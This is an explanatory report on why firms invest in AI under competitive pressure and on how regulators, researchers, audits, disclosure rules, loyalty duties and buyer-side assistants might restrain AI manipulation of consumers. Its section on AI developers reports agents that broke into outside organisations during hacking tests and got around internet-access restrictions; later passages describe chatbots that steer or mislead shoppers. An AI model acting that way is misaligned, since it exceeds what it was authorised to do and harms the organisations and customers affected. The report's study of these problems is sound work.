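
BCG, another consultancy, asked 640 chief executives which statement best described how they felt about investing in AI. The table, from BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), shows two of the answers.

| Market | Confident that AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
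| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

In every market, more chief executives chose confidence than pressure as the better description of what guides their spending. These figures may understate the pressure, because executives who felt both had to pick one, and few people like to say that fear guides their spending. Choosing pressure also didn't indicate where it came from. BCG's commentary suggests that Western executives may feel more of it because investors in Western markets watch short-term results closely.

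IBM asked a different question and got a much higher figure. In its *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth*, based on a 2025 survey, 64% of chief executives said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". The question covered technology in general, and a chief executive could agree with it on the basis of just one such investment.

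Half of the chief executives surveyed by BCG believed their jobs depended on getting AI right. Among other executives, more than half thought the chief executive or the board should resign if the company lost market share because of a poor AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). Chief executives may therefore feel competitive pressure from their boards even before their companies lose customers. Rework, citing BCG, reports that 61% of chief executives thought their boards were rushing the move to AI.

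The companies behind these surveys can gain business when executives fear falling behind on AI. BCG advises firms on AI, and IBM and Dataiku sell it. Fortune (2025) reports that in a survey commissioned by Dataiku, 74% of chief executives said they could lose their jobs within two years without measurable results from AI.

Executives' plans in case AI disappoints may be more informative. Only 6% of the 2,360 executives in BCG's full survey would cut their investment if it brought no financial benefit within a year, and 24% would increase it. Fear of rivals could explain this, but so could ordinary patience, since firms don't usually close a new factory after one bad year. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), only 10% of chief executives said that advanced AI was mainly driving growth, although nearly half had predicted in 2024 that it would by then. Even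 so, nearly three quarters now expect this by 2030.

### Telling firms what their rivals do

An experiment can test for the influence of rivals without asking firms about their motives. In *Innovation without borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues asked 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries to estimate what share of similar firms had invested in AI. On average, the firms' estimates for their own country were 14 percentage points too low. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy.

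Firms that received the information planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% among firms that did not. The information was assigned at random, so it must have caused this difference of more than a fifth. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic rivals it expected to invest in AI, a firm raised the planned AI share of its own investment by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no clear effect.

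A firm might respond to its rivals' AI spending because it fears losing customers, or because it takes that spending as a sign that AI works. Baumann and colleagues tried to separate these two reasons by comparing markets. A monopolist can learn from other firms but has no competitor to fear, so if fear matters, firms should respond more strongly where more of them compete. Firms did respond more strongly in those markets, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. The study also measured firms' plans, which they may not carry out.

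The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* describes an earlier experiment with roughly 3,000 Italian firms. In that experiment, however, learning about competitors hardly changed firms' plans for AI, though it made them more likely to plan to adopt robots. About half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, so there were fewer left to persuade. The two results are compatible if rivals mainly affect how much a firm spends on AI rather than whether it uses AI.

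### Profit, rivals or investors

These motives would show up differently in business data. A firm that uses AI because it is profitable should cut back when costs exceed benefits. Some firms do respond to costs, since about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their employer's use of AI. A firm that follows its rivals should spend more soon after they do, even if its own trials have gone badly. To detect this, researchers would need dated records of spending, returns and competitors' launches, but most companies keep their spending and returns private.

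*Caught up in the AI rat race* examines whether pressure from rivals' technology makes public companies overstate their AI investment. If firms want to impress investors, they should announce more investment than they make, and companies with traded shares should exaggerate more than family-owned ones. The pressure could also lead companies to understate their investment, because they may prefer to hide their plans from competitors. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that data on what firms do with AI and data on what investors think they do can lead to different conclusions.

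The profit and competitive motives also overlap. If a shop loses customers to a rival whose chatbot answers questions at midnight, buying a chatbot becomes profitable because the rival has one. The claim that competition drives deployment depends on whether the shop would have bought a chatbot even if the rival had none, which adoption figures cannot show.

### AI developers under pressure

Companies that build AI have made their choices more publicly. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), which is the same reasoning as in the two-firm race. The change is stronger evidence than a survey answer because a company that breaks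 a public promise can lose trust. But it doesn't prove that a pause would have been ruinous, since Anthropic also benefits from keeping its freedom to act.

Events later that year showed that developers can pause training and shelve releases. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent got around restrictions on internet access on 20 September, the company imposed a broader pause on training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in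 internal tests. Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during tests, and in August the company said it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept releasing models, so restraint was possible despite competition. But the August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The pauses also followed accidents that harmed or threatened other organisations, whereas an assistant that nudges customers towards an $80 kettle creates no such emergency. A developer whose software breaks into another company can expect investigations and perhaps lawsuits, so it bears part of the harm itself, unlike the firms in the two-firm game.

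On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

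A firm caught in a race would want an agreement to train more slowly, but so would a leading firm that hoped to keep its place. Letting in evaluators is much less of a burden on a company than training more slowly, and the companies left the slower pace to a future agreement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it doesn't assure a company that its rivals will also hold back.

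### How the pressure differs between industries

AI developers are a poor guide to other firms. BCG's respondents in technology expected to spend 2.1% of revenue on AI in 2026, and those in finance 2.0%. Insurers and energy companies both expected to increase their spending from 0.6% to 1.9%, while industrial and property firms planned a rise from 0.7% to 0.8%. Such low spending by manufacturers would be hard to explain if every firm had to match its rivals' AI or fail. A pump maker's customers probably care more about the price and quality of its pumps than about how it answers emails.

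High spending doesn't prove competition either. Public bodies and schools expected their spending to rise from 0.9% to 1.5%, although most of them have no competitor who could take their customers. They may be trying to save money or following fashion, and companies could have the same reasons.

The best evidence of pressure from rivals is a modest change in European firms' plans, which was largest in competitive markets. Reports of much stronger pressure come mostly from executives explaining their own spending and from companies that sell AI or advice about it. AI developers have also acted as if rivals limit their choices, but they have stopped when their models caused visible trouble.

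Consumer businesses fall between the extremes, with planned spending of 1.7% of revenue. McKinsey's respondents in consumer goods and retail most often reported using agents in marketing and sales. Respondents across all industries also most often credited AI with raising revenue in that area. These findings don't show whether a shop used AI to help customers find the right kettle or to talk them into an expensive one. A rival that sees only the higher sales has a reason to copy both practices.

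## Tests of what restrains manipulation

A rival can copy a shop's chatbot without knowing why it sells so well, but regulators, researchers and customers have to find out why if they want to stop the shop from misleading its customers. Most restraints on manipulation depend on how much these three groups can see from outside the firm.

### Why outsiders see so little

A researcher can study a feed by recording what it shows to test accounts. Chats are private, so Belli expects auditors to need users who will donate their conversations. Collecting these is slow, and the people who volunteer may differ from those who were misled. An auditor can also pose as a customer, but a new account has none of the history that a chatbot could use to identify someone who is easy to manipulate.

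Audits can easily miss rare misconduct. Suppose a shop's chatbot misleads one customer in 1,000. An auditor who runs 100 test chats has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching at least one case. These figures assume that test customers seem gullible as often as real ones do.

Steering is even harder to recognise, because each answer can be reasonable. If a commission raises the share of shoppers sent to the $80 kettle from 50% to 55%, no single recommendation can show the effect. An auditor would need about 1,600 chats with the commission and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only the company can switch the commission off.

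The company may also have changed the software by the time the auditor finishes. Researchers have therefore asked for records of platforms' constant A/B tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller. These records would show which versions a company rejected and what it would have gained or lost by choosing them.

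### Labels and full prices

Disclosure costs a company almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to inspect the software, but it may achieve little. More than half of the e-book readers who saw a "Sponsored" label still chose a promoted book, and labels on ordinary adverts are often no more effective. In 2016, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested labelled adverts that looked like news articles. Fewer than one in ten readers recognised them as advertising, though plain wording on the label helped.

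Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Their listeners made some allowance for the bias, but not enough.

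Disclosure works better when it changes what people compare. In 2015 the ticket site StubHub, which had been showing full prices from the start, tested showing some customers its fees only at checkout. Thomas Blake and colleagues report that those customers spent about 20% more than customers who saw the fees from the start. StubHub then went back to hiding the fees until checkout. Few competing firms would give up that much revenue voluntarily, and a firm that showed its fees upfront would look more expensive than its rivals.

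Since May 2025, a US rule has required sellers of event tickets and short stays to advertise the total price, including compulsory fees. Because all sellers must do this, honest ones don't look more expensive than their rivals just for showing the full price. But the rule doesn't cover optional extras, such as the hotel parking in Gabaix and Laibson's example. Similarly, a shop's chatbot could state every price correctly and still persuade a customer to buy a kettle that doesn't suit them.

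### Access to platforms' data

Platforms used to decide for themselves what researchers could see, and Belli lists cases in which they withdrew access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts. In 2023 Twitter ended free academic access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

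The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month to provide access, assess the risks their services create, and pay for independent audits. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, and that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services with these duties in August 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for AI platforms.

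Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. For data that anyone can see, they apply to the company. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7% of these requests by the Commission's count. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for this reason. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to let Democracy Reporting International, a group studying the Hungarian election, collect public posts without a quota. The ruling also means researchers can sue in their own country.

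X then promised in July to give researchers free access to data, decide on their applications faster and drop its contractual ban on collecting posts automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, calls this a victory but suspects X may only have wanted to avoid daily penalties. The Commission has disclosed few details, so researchers can find out how the changes work in practice only by applying again.

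Since 28 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for private data, which would include most of the evidence of manipulation. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data filed that same day. The Irish regulator refused it in February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. According to Bruns, regulators had approved no requests by mid-September 2026. The law's most powerful tool for outside research had therefore produced none, and nobody knows whether it will change what companies do.

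Much of the work of getting platform data falls on researchers, who must prepare a separate application for each platform and meet strict security standards. Ireland's regulator also carries a heavy load, since it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The companies' own risk reports don't make up for the difficulty of getting data. Scott and Jahangir found the reports so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

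Some companies are more open than others. TikTok approves about three quarters of applications for data access, while X rejects about three quarters, according to tracking described on Snurblog. But if only one company opens its records, it invites criticism that its secretive rivals escape. Companies can also easily end voluntary access, as the withdrawals before the DSA show.

Platforms object that the data are sensitive and that researchers might mishandle them. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that the access X offered researchers matched what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, so the objection is unconvincing for public posts. It is much stronger for private chats about illness or debt. Instead of sharing these chats, a company could run the researchers' tests on its own computers and release only the totals, provided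 an auditor checked that it had run them properly.

### What the law forbids

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct ban. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two further conditions hold:

- The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
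- This must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A shopper who overpays by $40 has probably not suffered significant harm. The article also counts harm to groups, so a million such shoppers might qualify, but no prominent case has settled this. Without the threshold, the ban might cover a chatbot that uses emotional pressure to get someone to stop smoking, but the threshold also excludes most everyday steering. Entrevue (2026) adds that it is difficult to tell legitimate help from the exploitation of someone's weakness.

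Consumer law sets a lower threshold for harm. Under EU rules, a commercial practice is generally unfair if it falls short of professional standards and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a practice aimed at a vulnerable group is judged by its effect on an average member of that group.

The DSA separately bans online platforms from deceiving or manipulating people through interface design. The fine on X also covered its blue tick, which looked like proof of identity although users could buy it. Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that endless scrolling, autoplay and other features of Facebook and Instagram may break the Act.

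In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. The FTC could show a court the screens that led customers to subscribe, whereas a chatbot might use different words to discourage each customer from cancelling. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the FTC was also investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an inquiry can obtain internal documents, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

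The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would make some of these cases easier. For certain practices, including addictive design and subscription traps, regulators would no longer have to show that the practice was likely to distort anyone's decision, according to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*. Companies would have to let adults switch off autoplay, some notifications and rewards for frequent use. Adults could also switch off features that simulate a personal relationship, which would affect companion apps, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

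The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that critics in the Parliament object that a switch hidden in the settings leaves the work to the user, and that some want addictive features off by default. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that both sides are partly right, since most people used the optional time limits, but the limits removed less than half of the estimated overuse.

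France may go further. On 10 November 2026 an expert commission gave President Macron 18 recommendations on chatbots. According to KultureGeek's *Une commission veut encadrer les chatbots IA en France*, they include a ban on adverts disguised as answers, clear labels on commercially influenced content, and a right for people to see what an assistant has inferred about their health, politics or finances and to refuse to let companies profit from those inferences.

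On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a non-binding charter on AI and children (AFP, *IA générative*, 2026). The charter's promises on safety and privacy for young users burden these companies much less than opening their advertising records would. A firm may also welcome a binding ban if it wants to stop using a profitable trick but fears that its rivals would continue.

Regulation can hurt small firms more than large ones. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones halved, according to a 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues. Some of those apps may have been abusing people's data, but others were probably useful. In reply to such worries, Belli argues that medicines, cars and food are more heavily regulated than AI and their makers have prospered. These examples show that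 an industry can survive strict rules, but they are weaker evidence about small firms, since a few large companies dominate carmaking. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to very large services, while the Digital Fairness Act would also cover small online shops.

### Assistants that work for the buyer

A shopper's own AI assistant could instead read the small print and cancel unwanted extras, which might protect her even if nobody audits the seller. But sellers will respond once many customers have such assistants. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated what sellers might do.

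In their market, language models played 200 people who sometimes rented cars and six competing rental firms. The firms charged around $70 a day for a car that cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees. They charged up to $15 for returning the car without enough fuel, and up to $12 for an extra that was selected by default, which the customer could cancel online before a deadline. Huang and Xiao then gave half of the customers an assistant.

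When the sellers' terms stayed fixed, an assistant that could cancel the extra itself saved its user $13.70 a day. When sellers could adapt, they raised the daily rate and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that $8.70, $3.70 came from making sure the customer had a car, because people without an assistant failed to complete a booking on about 15% of days and had to take expensive taxis.

In the simulation, customers without assistants paid only $0.40 a day more on average across thirty markets because others had them, and the margin of error included zero. Huang and Xiao had forecast an increase of $3.60 a day. In the hotel example, careless guests subsidize cheap rooms for careful ones, so making half of the customers careful should raise the price for the rest. The simulated sellers did raise the daily rate, but they also reduced the fees for everyone, which largely offset the increase.

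This result is encouraging but fragile. The first ten markets alone suggested a burden of about $1.70, and the outcome depended on which models played the sellers. The simulated customers were also unusually diligent. They opened the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas Huang and Xiao cite field research in which at most 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. Although they had the information, these customers cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals, compared with 93% when they had an assistant that only gave advice.

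Sellers can respond by making the assistant's job harder. When customers could cancel only by phone, at most 13% of those with assistants cancelled in time. The Digital Fairness Act would require subscriptions to be cancellable online, and a similar rule for extras would let assistants cancel those online too. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, businesses that use AI agents to conclude contracts would also have to ask consumers which purchases they want to confirm themselves, such as those above a certain price.

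Assistants can also raise prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with a high-quality product, a mid-range product and a cheap one. An assistant shows each shopper the two that suit them best. Some shoppers then see the mid-range product beside the cheap one, and others see it beside the high-quality one. The mid-range seller could win more of the thrifty shoppers by cutting its price, but it would earn less from the rest, so it may keep its price high. Its rivals then have less reason to cut theirs.

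Even accurate recommendations can leave a shopper worse off. Suppose a platform used to show her a $60 coffee machine worth $100 to her and a $25 one worth $30. The difference in quality stood out, so she bought the better machine and gained $40. Her new assistant correctly ranks that machine first, at a new price of $58, but shows it beside one that costs $38 and is worth $75 to her. These two are closer in quality, so the difference in price stands out instead. She buys the cheaper machine and gains $37, when the better one would have gained her $42.

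An AI agent that bought the best machine would avoid this mistake. But Guo and colleagues find that a seller of high-quality goods may then charge more, because the agent never underrates quality. These results are theoretical, and shoppers' total benefit can rise even when some shoppers lose. Still, the results show that testing how an assistant ranks products isn't enough to tell whether it helps people.

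Companies will offer such assistants without being forced to, because shoppers want them. Huang and Xiao note that some established sellers have resisted with lawsuits and technical barriers. If users pay for the assistant, poorer people may go without, and if sellers pay, its provider has a reason to make it favour them.

### A duty of loyalty

The law has long dealt with this conflict among people. An agent who acts for a client, such as a lawyer, must be loyal to the client and generally can't take money from the other side without the client's informed consent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that current methods of training models leave out loyalty and conflicts of interest. They would use the law as a list of goals for developers to build in, and they don't want courts to treat software like a human agent, who responds to incentives and penalties.

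Under such a duty, a flight assistant could take an airline's commission only if its user knew about it and agreed. Some evidence suggests that this helps when the advisers are human. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in US states where brokers did and didn't owe clients such a duty. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. Earning 5.25% a year instead of 5% would add almost $13,000 to a $100,000 investment over twenty years.

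It is uncertain whether software would behave as well. In the flight-booking experiments, instructing models to act only for the customer often helped, but it backfired with GPT-5.1. Developers would therefore have to test whether a model acts for the customer, as well as instructing it to.

If the law required an assistant to be loyal to its users, the company would lose commissions and might charge users instead, which could mean some people couldn't afford it. The company could still show adverts beside the answers. A company might promise loyalty to attract customers, but customers can't easily check that promise, and a legal duty would make it more credible by letting them sue. The duty fits a personal assistant better than a shop's own chatbot, since people don't expect a salesman to work for the customer. A shop can still be responsible for what its chatbot tells people. In 2024 a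 Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount.

### Changing what the software is rewarded for

A company could remove some of the incentive to manipulate by changing its software's goal, while other restraints try to limit manipulation without removing that incentive. For example, it could rank posts by what people say they want. In the experiment by Milli and colleagues, this made Twitter's feed less angry, though mostly by hiding posts from political opponents. Very large platforms in the EU must already offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but using it is optional, and switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on opinions.

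Facebook's experience shows when a company will change its goal without being forced to. In 2020 The New York Times reported that Facebook had surveyed users about which posts were bad for the world and trained software to rank such posts lower. People saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce visits. By contrast, Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that sending people fewer notifications reduced their use of Facebook at first but increased it over a year. A company willing to wait can profit from that change, but a manager judged on quarterly figures might cancel it before the gain appeared.

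Satisfaction is also an imperfect goal, because people may be satisfied with flattery or with a purchase they never learn was bad. A company could reduce this problem by asking customers later whether they are satisfied, such as after they have used a kettle for six months or compared their pension with others. That costs more than counting clicks and yields far less data, so it is easier for a large firm than for a small one.

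Developers can also test how a model behaves as a seller before they release it. As in the simulated tool market, they can give the model a poor product and a sales target, then count its unsupported claims. The main cost is computing. A developer can advertise a good result but has little reason to publish a bad one, so independent testing matters. The French commission wants outside evaluations before release and regular checks afterwards. It would require developers to show that their models don't exploit users' weaknesses.

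A model that passes such a test may still mislead people when a shop gives it different instructions. Testers can try the instructions that an unscrupulous shop might write, but they can't anticipate all of them. The shop would also need to test its finished chatbot, after any later training on sales. A small shop could hardly afford thousands of test chats, so the developer or the platform that hosts the chatbot would be better placed to run them.
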